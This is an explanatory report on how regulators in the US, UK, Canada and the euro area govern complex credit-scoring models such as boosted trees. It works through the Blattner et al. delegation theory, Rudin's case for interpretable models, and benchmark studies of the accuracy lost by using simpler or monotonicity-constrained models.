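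The 2011 guidance asked banks to work out whether such a miss came from an omitted factor, a wrongly specified interaction or chance. With the scorecard, validators can compare predicted and actual defaults in each of 12 bands, most of which contain many loans. This is harder with the trees, because the error may lie in one combination of factors. Suppose 150 of the borrowers had a late payment, high card use and a short history, and the trees predicted 30 defaults among them. If 38 default, that is over a quarter more than predicted, but in a group this small chance alone could produce anything from about 20 to 40. The bank may therefore know that its model is wrong without being able to locate the error.

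Because repayment results come in slowly, the agencies also wanted early-warning measures. One example is the share of borrowers who miss one of their first three payments. Such measures work equally well for any type of model.

The validators could still approve the boosted-tree model, perhaps with a cap on loan size and the old scorecard running alongside for a year. Each stage of validation would have taken more time and expertise than it did for the scorecard, and at a bank where few people understand boosted trees, most of them may work for the team that built the model. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to the joint text, stated that model risk rises with complexity. Banks were expected to manage that risk and could do so by paying for more checking.

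The agencies had already accepted some models whose code a bank could not read, because companies that sell models often keep the code secret. For these models, the 2011 guidance allowed a bank to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, along with the seller's evidence and the bank's own loan results.

### The 2026 guidance, clause by clause

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13. It is about half as long, and the agencies presented it as more flexible.

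| Clause | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only "complex" methods; "mathematical" dropped; simple arithmetic and fixed rules without such theories excluded |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and standing to bring about change |
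| Who validates | Generally people separate from development, with pay and authority to match | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| Use before validation | Where validation is not feasible, with other controls | Also for an urgent business need, with other controls |
| Later reviews | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Conceptual soundness | Published research and industry practice should support the design | Interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than evaluating theory |
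| Monitoring and outcomes | Detailed advice on overrides, code checks and back-tests | Both kept, in brief |
| Board and auditors | Annual policy review and a list of audit tasks | Clear roles; auditors assess whether practices are effective |
| Inventory | Detailed list of contents | Enough information to understand the risks |
| Bought-in models | Same principles, with more outside testing if the code is secret | Same principles |
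| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Under the clause that attracted most attention, non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote still allows supervisors to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. The clause restates rules the agencies adopted in 2021 on the status of all their guidance, so it is less of a change than it appears. Examiners can still criticise a bank that loses control of its lending model, but they now have to explain why that is dangerous rather than point to a missing annual review.

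How much this matters depends on how readily examiners criticise banks. In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat, urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was worried about AI-enabled cyber risks, but a higher threshold would also make it harder for examiners to criticise a badly validated credit model. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the agencies also want to extend the no-criticism approach to their guidance on outside suppliers.

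A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still fall within the guidance if it has significant exposure to model risk because its models are numerous and complex. A small bank with a plain scorecard can probably ignore the guidance, but one that uses machine learning throughout its lending may not be able to. Complexity also matters in the new definition of a model. A fixed limit on debt relative to income probably no longer counts as a model. A scorecard fitted by logistic regression probably still does, though a bank could dispute whether one with four rows is "complex".

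For boosted trees, the most useful change concerns conceptual soundness. The agencies acknowledge that, for some models, evaluating the theory may be less practical than using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. The invented bank no longer needs a theory for the 40-point interaction and could instead present SHAP results and a comparison with its old scorecard. This is realistic, since nobody had such a theory. But the agencies did not define interpretability measures or explain how a bank should establish that they describe the model accurately. The CFPB's 2022 circular, now withdrawn, had raised the same question.

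The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their general risk management for these systems. The guidance still covers other AI models, including boosted trees and conventional neural networks. It therefore gives a bank detailed principles for a regression model but none for a language model that helps decide who gets a loan, even though the 2026 text still treats complexity as increasing risk.

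The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also rescinded the OCC's 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The 1997 bulletin, whose appendix covered both bank safety and legal compliance, was the only rescinded text devoted specifically to credit scoring, and the agencies did not replace it.

### What examiners were asking in 2026

In the same bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, which would seek views from banks and the public without imposing rules. In July, the consultancy CRA still described the request as planned in its *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. The FDIC published a separate request that covers AI threats, but it concerns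 the agency's examinations of banks' information technology (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for the request. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said that by June the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending. Examiners also asked about outside suppliers, client data, human oversight, plans for failures and whether the bank had a "kill switch". One person said that AI came up in every examination. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October the questions had shifted towards AI agents. Examiners asked what limits banks placed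 on agents, whether people remained involved in key decisions and whether a bank could audit what an agent had done.

In both months, the sources said that regulators were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. None of the reported questions concerned how complex a lending model could be. In May, the OCC listed lack of explainability and difficulty of validation among the problems of advanced AI, but also wrote that banks might consider making more use of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

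State regulators supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners could use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* gives the example of a company that claims to use no AI but might still have to show its list of software and suppliers, since a supplier could have added AI in a routine update. The article also notes that the questions may go to nonbank financial companies, which the federal model risk guidance does not cover.

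The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). (Federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind.) Examiners are to judge a system by the consequences of its mistakes rather than by its technical sophistication. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's example tiers put real-time credit decisions in the highest-risk group and AI-assisted underwriting in the next one. One scoring factor is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice, which connects the supervisors' checks to the applicant's right to reasons. Non-generative models, including boosted trees, stay under the April guidance.

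The OCC also recognised that ordinary validation may not be enough for a system that changes often or gives different answers to similar questions. If a bank relies on a person to approve the system's actions, that person needs the expertise, information, authority and time to refuse, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. This resembles the old test of effective challenge, but applies to single decisions instead of whole models. The framework creates no new requirements, but banks typically comply closely with such guidance, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, so it may gain some of the force of the 2011 text.

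### Rules in the UK, Canada and the euro area

Supervisors elsewhere have not followed the US agencies in loosening their expectations, and CRA calls the international approaches increasingly divergent. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's banking supervisor, issued statement SS1/23 in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models for setting capital and covers all their models, including those for lending. Banks must sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, and a senior manager must be personally responsible for model risk. When rating the complexity of models that use newer techniques, a bank can consider how interpretable they are, so a less interpretable model may be placed in a higher tier and validated more often and more thoroughly. The PRA also encourages banks to apply similar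 controls to important rule-based methods, which the US agencies have now taken out of scope.

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, first issued its guideline E-23 for banks and other deposit-takers in 2017. A revised version, published in September 2025, takes effect in May 2027 and extends to insurers. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, with no exemption for generative systems. Each institution gives its models a risk rating, which determines how much testing, monitoring and senior approval they need. Complexity and autonomy, among other factors, can raise the rating, but an institution can still use a complex model if it does the additional work.

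The euro area has a stricter rule for models that determine bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under the standard method, a bank needs roughly €600 of capital for a typical €10,000 consumer loan. A bank that uses its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default might need only €400, so it has an incentive to make those estimates low. EU law therefore requires banks to get a supervisor's permission before using such a model or materially changing it. For the largest banks, that supervisor is the European Central Bank. Under its guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, banks may use machine learning if the model is adequately explainable and performs well enough to justify its complexity. The bank must also use the same ratings in approving loans, so it can't easily keep a readable model for the supervisor while using an unrelated one to make loans.

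| Rules | Who must approve a model before use | Effect on a complex model |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2011 guidance | The bank itself | More documentation and testing |
| US, 2026 guidance | The bank itself | More testing if the model is also important; fewer fixed steps |
| UK, SS1/23 | The bank itself | May move into a higher tier with closer validation |
| Canada, E-23 | The institution itself | May get a higher risk rating, with more testing and senior approval |
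| Euro area, capital models | The supervisor | Permission depends on explainability and on performance that justifies the complexity |

None of these rules bans boosted trees or any other type of model. The euro-area rules come closest, because the supervisor can refuse a bank permission to use a model for calculating capital. Before using boosted trees for that purpose, a euro-area bank has to persuade the supervisor that a simpler model would not do nearly as well. A US bank could start lending with boosted trees once its own validators were satisfied, and an examiner who disagreed would have to object afterwards. A euro-area bank that uses boosted trees only to screen applicants, and keeps them out of its capital calculation, doesn't need the European Central Bank's permission.

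## Theory: when it pays to allow only simple models

A regulator worried about complex credit models can ban them, or allow them and check some part of what they do. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compare these options in a mathematical model and then test them on credit records. They find that a ban is the better choice only if the regulator and the lender want very different things, if simple models predict almost as well, or if checks can't detect the difference in their aims.

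### The regulator, the lender and the simple description

The lender builds a credit model and wants it to predict as accurately as possible. The regulator also values accuracy, but has a further aim, such as a smaller difference between racial groups or predictions that hold up in a recession. Economists call this a delegation problem: one party lets another choose because the other has better tools, but limits the choice because their aims differ.

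In older delegation models, the party setting the limits can see what the other party chose. Here the regulator can't examine the lender's whole model, because the model has too many parameters or the lender keeps it secret. The regulator sees only a simple description, which Blattner and colleagues define as a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen factors. This is roughly the short scorecard that best imitates the boosted trees. Many different models can have the same description.

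The regulator first sets the weights that the description must show, and the lender then picks the model it likes best among those that fit the description. Each side judges a model by the squared difference between the model's prediction for an applicant and the prediction that side considers ideal, averaged over all applicants. Under this measure, the lender puts the required weights on the described factors and keeps its own preferred choices for everything else.

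Under a ban, the lender may use only models that are simple enough to be their own description. The regulator then controls the whole model, but loses any pattern that a simple model can't hold. Its choice comes down to comparing two costs:

cost of a ban = average of (regulator's ideal − closest simple rule)²

cost of a check = average of (gap between the two ideals − closest simple description of that gap)²

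Allowing only simple models works better when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe simply than the difference between the regulator's aims and the lender's.

### A worked example

Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with two independent yes-or-no factors. Suppose that half of all applicants have a late payment and 30 percent have high card use (these figures are invented). High card use is more common in a protected group, so the regulator wants it to count for less than the lender does, but the two agree on everything else.

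In the regulator's ideal model, card use has a weight of 0.2, so high card use raises the predicted probability of default by 20 percentage points on average. The interaction between card use and late payments has a weight of 0.4, and the increase is 40 points for people with a late payment and zero for people without one. The lender gives card use a weight of 0.3, which is 0.1 higher than in the regulator's model.

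| Applicant | Share of applicants | Regulator's ideal | Simple rule using late payments only | Lender's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, low card use | 35% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Clean record, high card use | 15% | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Late payment, low card use | 35% | 30% | 42% | 27% |
| Late payment, high card use | 15% | 70% | 42% | 77% |

The simple rule must assign the same number to everyone with a late payment, and the best choice is their average, 42 percent. That is 12 points too high for some and 28 points too low for the rest, so the ban raises the regulator's expected squared error by 0.35 × 0.12² + 0.15 × 0.28² = 0.0168.

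Now suppose the regulator allows the complex model and checks only how it treats late payments. The description shows an average prediction of 10 percent for clean records and 42 percent for late payers. The regulator's and the lender's ideal models both give these averages, so the lender passes the check and uses its own model. The regulator's loss is the variance of card use (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21) times the squared gap between the weights the two want, or 0.0021, an eighth of its loss under the ban. The ban is better for the regulator only if the gap exceeds about 0.28, meaning that the lender wants a weight of more than 0.48 where the regulator wants 0.2.

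A check on card use does much better. The regulator's ideal model gives an average prediction of 20 percent for people with low card use and 40 percent for people with high card use, while the lender's gives 17 and 47. If the regulator requires averages of 20 and 40, the lender has to add 3 points to every prediction in the low-use group and subtract 7 from every prediction in the high-use group. This produces the regulator's ideal model, so the loss disappears however large the gap was.

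An ordinary explanation tool would not have led to this check, because it identifies the factors that account for most of a model's behaviour, and in the lender's model late payments account for more of the variation than card use does (0.0256 against 0.0189). Its description would be accurate but would not help this regulator. If the lender's weight on card use rose above about 0.35, the tool would identify card use instead, so in this example it detects only large disagreements.

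The gap of 0.1 can be derived from a regulator's dislike of unequal outcomes, which Blattner and colleagues show how to turn into a target prediction for each applicant. Suppose the protected group makes up 20 percent of all applicants, 34 percent of those with high card use and 14 percent of the others. If the regulator counts each unit of difference between the groups' average predictions as a loss of 0.16, its ideal prediction is 7 percentage points below the lender's for applicants with high card use and 3 points above it for those with low card use, as in the table.

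This kind of check describes a model with one line per factor, so it can't detect a disagreement that is only about the interaction. In that case, a ban that permits a two-row scorecard would give the regulator a loss of 0.0084, while a check on both rows would give a loss of 0.0525 times the squared gap in the interaction weights. The ban is better for the regulator if that gap is larger than 0.4, the size of the interaction itself.

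In another case, the simple rule itself causes the conflict. Suppose the regulator agrees with the lender about the risk of every applicant in the table but cares most about young borrowers, 60 percent of whom have high card use. The simple rule allows only one risk estimate for all late payers, and the best one is 42 percent for the lender's customers but 54 percent for the young. A complex model satisfies both sides by giving 30 percent to late payers with low card use and 70 percent to those with high card use. This result assumes plenty of data on everyone the regulator cares about, so it may not hold for the kinds of people that lenders refuse.

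### The credit bureau study

Blattner and colleagues then took about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on more than 200,000 of the files, using 518 factors to predict whether the borrower would default within two years, and kept the rest for testing. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, which classed about 20 percent of the people as minorities, but did not give this information to the trees. The simulated lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85 percent.

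Their first simulated regulator wanted similar predictions for minority and other applicants. It could see a description with five factors, either those that best predicted repayment (the general method) or those that best predicted whether an applicant belonged to a minority (the targeted method). For comparison, the researchers fitted a linear model with only five factors.

| Model | Gap in approval rates, in percentage points | Squared error |
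|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no check | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general check | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted check | Below 0.1 | 0.1031 |
| Five-factor model, lender's version | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five-factor model, regulator's version | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The trees with a targeted check were both fairer and more accurate than either simple model. The paper's introduction understates how much the simple models narrowed the approval gap. It says a simple model cut the gap by only 1.0 percentage point, but in the results the gap fell *to* 1.0 point in the regulator's version and 1.8 points in the lender's. Simple models therefore removed most of the gap, and their main weakness was accuracy.

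The general method favoured signs of past trouble, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue, while the targeted one leaned towards signs of access to credit, such as the average card limit and whether the person had recently been paying off card balances in full. The check worked by changing how much such factors counted. Under the general check, for example, the weight on the share of overdue accounts fell from 0.256 to 0.143, so a 10-percentage-point rise in that share raised the predicted default rate by 1.1 points less than before.

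The other simulated regulator cared about recessions. The researchers added 50,000 people whom card issuers had recently rejected and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad times. The regulator counted only errors in bad times, while the lender gave them a weight of 20 percent. The regulator did best with checked trees, which had an error of 0.156 in bad times. Unchecked trees were slightly worse for it than its own five-factor model (0.178 against 0.175), so it gained from complexity only when it could also constrain the model.

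Blattner and colleagues conclude that lender and regulator both prefer checked complex models to simple ones. In the recession case, that conclusion depends on who sets the weights in the simple model. Under the study's error weighting for the lender, the weighted error is 0.131 for the trees with a targeted check, 0.142 for the regulator's five-factor model and 0.123 for the lender's own. A lender free to fit its own short scorecard would therefore prefer a ban on complex models to the check. In the theory, a ban gives the regulator control of every weight, but US supervisors leave the weights to the bank.

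Five factors is also a low limit, below what a typical scorecard uses, and the model had to choose them from 518. A linear model using all 518 had a squared error of 0.0959, so about 85 percent of the trees' accuracy advantage over the five-factor model came from using more factors rather than a more complex kind of model. Logistic regression on all the factors reached an AUC of 0.863, against 0.867 for the trees. Even a single commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, well below the five-factor model's and equal to that of the trees with a targeted check. Blattner and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten and twenty factors and got the same ranking, which answers part of this objection. They did not test a carefully built scorecard or trees limited to one factor each, the models a bank would probably use if a regulator banned more complex ones.

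### Rudin's case for a ban

Rudin disputes the premise that simple models are much less accurate. She argues that when the data are meaningful facts, as in credit files, well-prepared simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones. In the theory, a ban on complex models would then sacrifice almost no accuracy, and a regulator should choose it over any check that lets even a small disagreement through. The next section looks at measurements of whether she is right about lending.

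She also argues that being able to see how a model works helps people improve the data. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the methods differed by at most 1 percent on any given dataset. The team made larger gains when it could see what a model was doing and used that to find and correct errors in the data. Similarly, a reader of a credit scorecard could notice that a row has the wrong sign because two lenders code missed payments differently. The theory leaves out this benefit because it assumes the data are fixed and correct.

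Rudin warns that anyone can manufacture a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability by removing parts of a complex model until it performs badly. The five-factor model in the credit bureau study could be criticised on those grounds. But Rudin admits that good interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack people with that expertise. A ban on complex models would impose this burden on small lenders as well as large ones.

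Complicated models also lead to more data-entry errors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of all assessments will contain an error. A three-line rule list based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

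Rudin suggests two possible mandates. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the strict version so that the user must show that no interpretable model has similar accuracy, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. That is hard to show, since a lender can't try every possible model. The weaker mandate is easier to meet, and it would help regulators estimate how much accuracy would be lost under a ban, which they need for the theory's comparison.

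Rudin's best-known objection, that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, is weaker against the check that Blattner and colleagues propose. Their description is an average, not an explanation of any one decision, and it succeeds if it reveals the disagreement. In the worked example, the check on late payments was perfectly accurate and still missed the problem. The objection is much stronger for applicants who receive a notice, because they need the reasons to be true of their own cases.

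### Would readable models invite gaming?

Lenders sometimes defend secrecy by arguing that people would manipulate a scoring rule they could read. The hypothetical applicant who scored 150 could borrow from her brother to pay off her credit card a week before applying. She would gain 35 points because the debt to her brother appears in no credit file, but she would be no safer a borrower.

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, define the price of transparency as the designer's cost when users can see the rule and respond to it, divided by the cost when the rule is hidden. If a lender loses $1.1 million a year with a published scorecard and would lose $1 million with a secret one, its price of transparency is 1.1.

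The price may also be below 1. Rudin replies that a rule people can game was probably badly designed, since raising a credit score should mean becoming a better credit risk. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives this reply some formal support. It finds that a firm gains by publishing its algorithm under a broad set of conditions, and that in some cases the algorithm even predicts better afterwards. Publication can lead people to put effort into the things the firm wants to encourage. If applicants know that a late payment lowers their score by 40 points, some will set up automatic payments. Users do not always gain, since an effort to look creditworthy may not set anyone apart if everyone has to make it.

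There is little evidence of real harm from gaming. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* that they knew of no study documenting that explanations had helped anyone attack a model. The argument also concerns what applicants see, whereas a supervisor can read a bank's model in confidence. Blattner and colleagues assume this kind of private disclosure. The risk of gaming may be a reason to keep points tables from the public, but it does not justify using a model that a supervisor can't read.

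### Can explanation rules harm the people they protect?

Mohammadi and colleagues model two competing firms, such as lenders using AI. The firms first choose how fully to explain their decisions, then the quality of their product, and then its price. Customers differ in how much they value quality and explanations. A policymaker can require a certain level of explanation, set a level that firms may adopt or ignore, or do nothing.

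Mandatory explanations often raise total welfare in this model. But requiring full explanations can leave both firms and customers worse off, and an optional standard or no rule sometimes does as well as a mandate. This is because of how lenders compete. If one offers detailed explanations and the other brief ones, they appeal to different customers and don't have to compete only on price. A uniform rule removes that difference, which can set off an unsustainable price war and leaves customers with less variety.

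The model is a weak argument against telling applicants why a lender refused them. It treats an explanation as a product feature and lets customers choose which firm to buy from, but a refused applicant has no such choice. Congress wanted the reasons lenders give to deter discrimination and help people correct wrong information, and the model appears to include neither benefit. It also omits some drawbacks of a mandate, because it assumes that explanations cost nothing to produce and ignores gaming. Its most useful lesson for credit is probably that more explanation isn't always better, so a regulator should ask what a given disclosure is for before requiring it in full.

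### What the regulator has to know

The case for checking complex models instead of banning them depends most on the regulator knowing where its interests differ from the lender's. Blattner and colleagues assume in their main results that the regulator knows the true pattern of risk among borrowers. In the credit bureau study, the researchers used the same data to train the boosted trees that the regulator would ideally want, then used those trees to set the weights that the lender's description had to show. A real supervisor would need similar data, similar skill and a precise statement of what it wanted. The US rules described earlier call for banks to explain and test their models, but don't set numbers that an explanation has to match.

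In the worked example, suppose the regulator knows that the lender's weight on one factor is off by some amount (the gap) but not which factor, and thinks late payments and card use are equally likely. If it checks card use, half the time it is right and loses nothing. The other half, the whole disagreement about late payments gets through, and the loss is 0.25 times the squared gap. The ban is then the better choice if the gap exceeds about 0.37, whereas it is never better if the regulator knows which factor to check. A ban therefore protects a regulator that doesn't know where to look, because the loss under a ban is the same whichever factor is off.

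Blattner and colleagues show that their result on targeted checks still holds when the regulator has only a belief about the data, provided it chooses the check that is best on average. They mostly set aside the case where the lender knows things the regulator doesn't. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) studies a related case, in which one party supplies a prediction algorithm and may leave the decision to another party with private information and different aims. A bank that gives a loan officer a score might be in a similar position. In some circumstances, the first party does better by providing no algorithm than by providing the most informative one, a possibility that the simpler theory doesn't allow for.

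The choice of squared error also matters, because it makes the lender care about every prediction, while real lenders care most about who falls on which side of a cut-off. Suppose the invented lender refuses anyone with a predicted default rate above 15 percent. It rates people with a clean record and high card use at 17 percent and wants to refuse them. The regulator rates them at 10 percent and wants them approved. To pass the check, the lender's predictions for everyone with high card use must average 40 percent. The lender can meet this by predicting 16 percent for those with clean records and 64 percent for the late payers. Both figures are above 15 percent, so it passes the check and still refuses both groups, just as it would at 17 and 77 percent.

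The same cut-off also makes the ban look better, because the simple rule's errors of 12 and 28 points don't change any decisions. Like the regulator's ideal model, the rule approves everyone with a clean record and refuses everyone with a late payment. The errors would still matter if the lender used its predictions to set interest rates or credit limits. Blattner and colleagues expect similar results for yes-or-no decisions, but note that the loss from a ban would then depend on applicants near the cut-off.

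A regulator could also wait and penalise lenders for bad outcomes, such as excess defaults. Blattner and colleagues regard this as a useful addition to checking models before use, but not a replacement. Defaults show up late, and a regulator can't easily tell whether a bad model or a bad economy caused them, so lenders that fear punishment for bad luck may become too cautious.

Regulators can learn about lenders' incentives from experience, and US fair lending supervisors have had decades of it. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an empirical study of this supervision, concludes that active enforcement can get firms to adopt good practices they might not adopt voluntarily. It also concludes that regulators find it hard to predict how firms will respond to a rule, and a targeted check requires that knowledge. Supervision is confidential by design, which may make lenders more candid with examiners.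 But confidentiality also keeps outside researchers from finding out which checks work, and it can entrench weaker methods that the industry prefers.

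## Benchmarks and lending records: what a simpler model costs

Whether a ban on complex credit models is worthwhile depends on how much worse simple models predict. Researchers have tried to measure this gap for more than twenty years, usually by testing many methods on the same loan data. Their estimates range from zero to about 0.05 in AUC, partly because some teams prepared the simple model much more carefully than others did.

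### Forty-one methods on eight datasets

*Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) is one of the best-known comparisons. It tests 41 methods on eight sets of consumer loans, ranging from 690 to 150,000 records, and ranks the methods by six measures of accuracy. Logistic regression came 16th overall. Ensembles that combine different kinds of model, such as a regression, some trees and a neural network, took the first eleven places. A random forest, which averages many trees grown on random samples of the loans, came 12th.

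More complex models did not reliably do better. A neural network finished only two places above logistic regression, and one version of boosted trees finished three places below it. The experiment predates the boosted-tree software that now does best in such comparisons. The most complex methods, which pick a different mix of models for each applicant, came 32nd and last.

The team also estimated the cost of each model's mistakes, because ranks don't show how much a lender would gain. They set the cost of refusing a good applicant at 1 and the cost of accepting a defaulter at values from 2 to 50. On average across these ratios, the neural network's mistakes cost 3.4 percent less than logistic regression's, the random forest's 5.7 percent less and the top-ranked ensemble's 4.8 percent less, so the most accurate model was not the most profitable. At the invented lender's ratio of 20 to 1, both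 the random forest and the neural network saved more than the top-ranked ensemble.

### The FICO challenge

In a 2018 competition, FICO gave data scientists about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit. Entrants used 23 variables from each application to predict who would fall 90 days behind on payments within two years. They had to explain both the model as a whole and its individual predictions, and the model had to respect monotonicity constraints on several of the variables.

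Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* that FICO did not ask for a model that people could read. Entrants could build a black box and explain it afterwards. Chen's team, which included Rudin, built a readable model instead. They admitted that this might suit FICO's customers better than FICO, which could have commercial reasons to keep a formula secret.

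Their model sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. Each group has its own small scorecard, which gives a probability of default, and a second stage combines the ten probabilities into one, weighting each. One of the facts is a summary risk score, on which a lower number means more risk. Everyone who has such a score starts at −1.094 points. The model adds 0.768 if the score is below 81, another 0.595 below 76, another 0.748 below 71 and another 0.782 below 64. The fitting software sets the size of each addition but can't make any of them negative, so a worse score can never lower the estimated risk.

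*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared this model with common alternatives. The team held back a tenth of the data at a time, tested the models on it and averaged the ten results. They fitted the alternatives twice, once to the original facts and once to the same facts divided into bands.

| Model | AUC, original facts | AUC, banded facts |
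|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| One large scorecard with monotonicity constraints | | 0.805 |
| Readable two-layer model | | 0.806 |

Dividing the facts into bands raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.030. Replacing logistic regression with boosted trees raised it by 0.011 on the original facts and not at all on the banded ones. The differences within the last column are much smaller than the variation between held-back tenths of the data, about 0.025, so the models in that column are best treated as tied. FICO gave the entry its Recognition Award.

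The result supports Rudin's view that well-prepared simple models perform about as well as complex ones when the facts are meaningful, but it comes from one small and unusual dataset in which about half the borrowers defaulted. Boosted trees choose their own cut-offs, so they shouldn't need bands. Their improvement with bands suggests that the trees fitted to the original facts had picked up noise, some of which more careful tuning might have removed. In an earlier draft of their benchmark, Lessmann and colleagues warned that researchers tend to be better at using their own method than the ones they compare it with. The model is also less readable than it looks, because a refusal traced to the summary risk score leads to another formula that the model does not explain.

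### What a monotonicity constraint costs

A lender that keeps boosted trees can still apply monotonicity constraints to them. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the effect on accuracy using five public datasets and three libraries, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. For each of the fifteen dataset-library pairs, he fitted one model with constraints and one without. Both used the same training loans, factors and range of settings (up to 625 combinations), so any difference in accuracy should come from the constraints. He then resampled the test loans 1,000 times to estimate how much the result could vary by chance.

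Koklev reports the loss as a share of the unconstrained model's AUC:

loss = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints

| Dataset | Records | Factors constrained | Average AUC loss | Range across libraries | AUC loss with signs reversed (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | −0.5% to 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 2.0% to 2.9% | about 4% |
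| Taiwan credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% to 0.1% | 9.7% |

If an unconstrained model had an AUC of 0.80, the worst loss in the table, 2.9 percent, would lower it to 0.777. Since guessing scores 0.5, the model would lose nearly 8 percent of its 0.30 advantage over guessing. A loss of 0.2 percent would lower the AUC to 0.798, a difference few lenders would notice.

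Constraints reduced performance least on the two largest datasets. Koklev argues that with plentiful data the software learns the true direction of each effect anyway, so a correct constraint takes little away and may stop the model from fitting noise. On German Credit, CatBoost did slightly better with constraints, though with only 300 test loans this could be chance. The loss was largest on the Polish dataset, probably because it combined many constraints with a moderate number of records. Constraining most of the factors isn't enough to cause much of a loss, since performance barely fell on Give Me Some Credit with 60 percent of its factors constrained. But five datasets are too few to separate the effect of dataset size from that of the share of factors constrained, and the Polish one covers companies rather than consumers.

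AUC measures only ranking, so it misses some of the accuracy lost by using a simpler model. On the Polish data, the squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by 12.9 percent, compared with a 2.4 percent loss in ranking performance. On the other four datasets, the squared error rose by less than 1 percent on average. Such increases matter to lenders that use the probabilities to set interest rates or capital, but not to those that only rank applicants.

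Koklev constrained the direction of a factor's effect only if economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data all agreed on it. He left doubtful factors unconstrained, such as age, because risk may fall and then rise again as people get older. His figures therefore measure the performance lost to constraints that were probably correct. A rule that forced a direction on every factor could reduce performance more.

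To test the effect of false constraints, he reversed the signs, so that more missed payments, for example, could only lower the estimated risk. The average loss in AUC rose from 0.9 percent to 8.6 percent. On Give Me Some Credit it was 21.2 percent, which would reduce an AUC of 0.80 to 0.63. The software can't use such a factor in its true direction and does best by largely ignoring it, so the loss roughly measures how much the factor had contributed to the model's performance. Reversing the signs may have done less additional harm on the Polish data because they have 64 overlapping financial ratios, while Give Me Some Credit has only ten factors.

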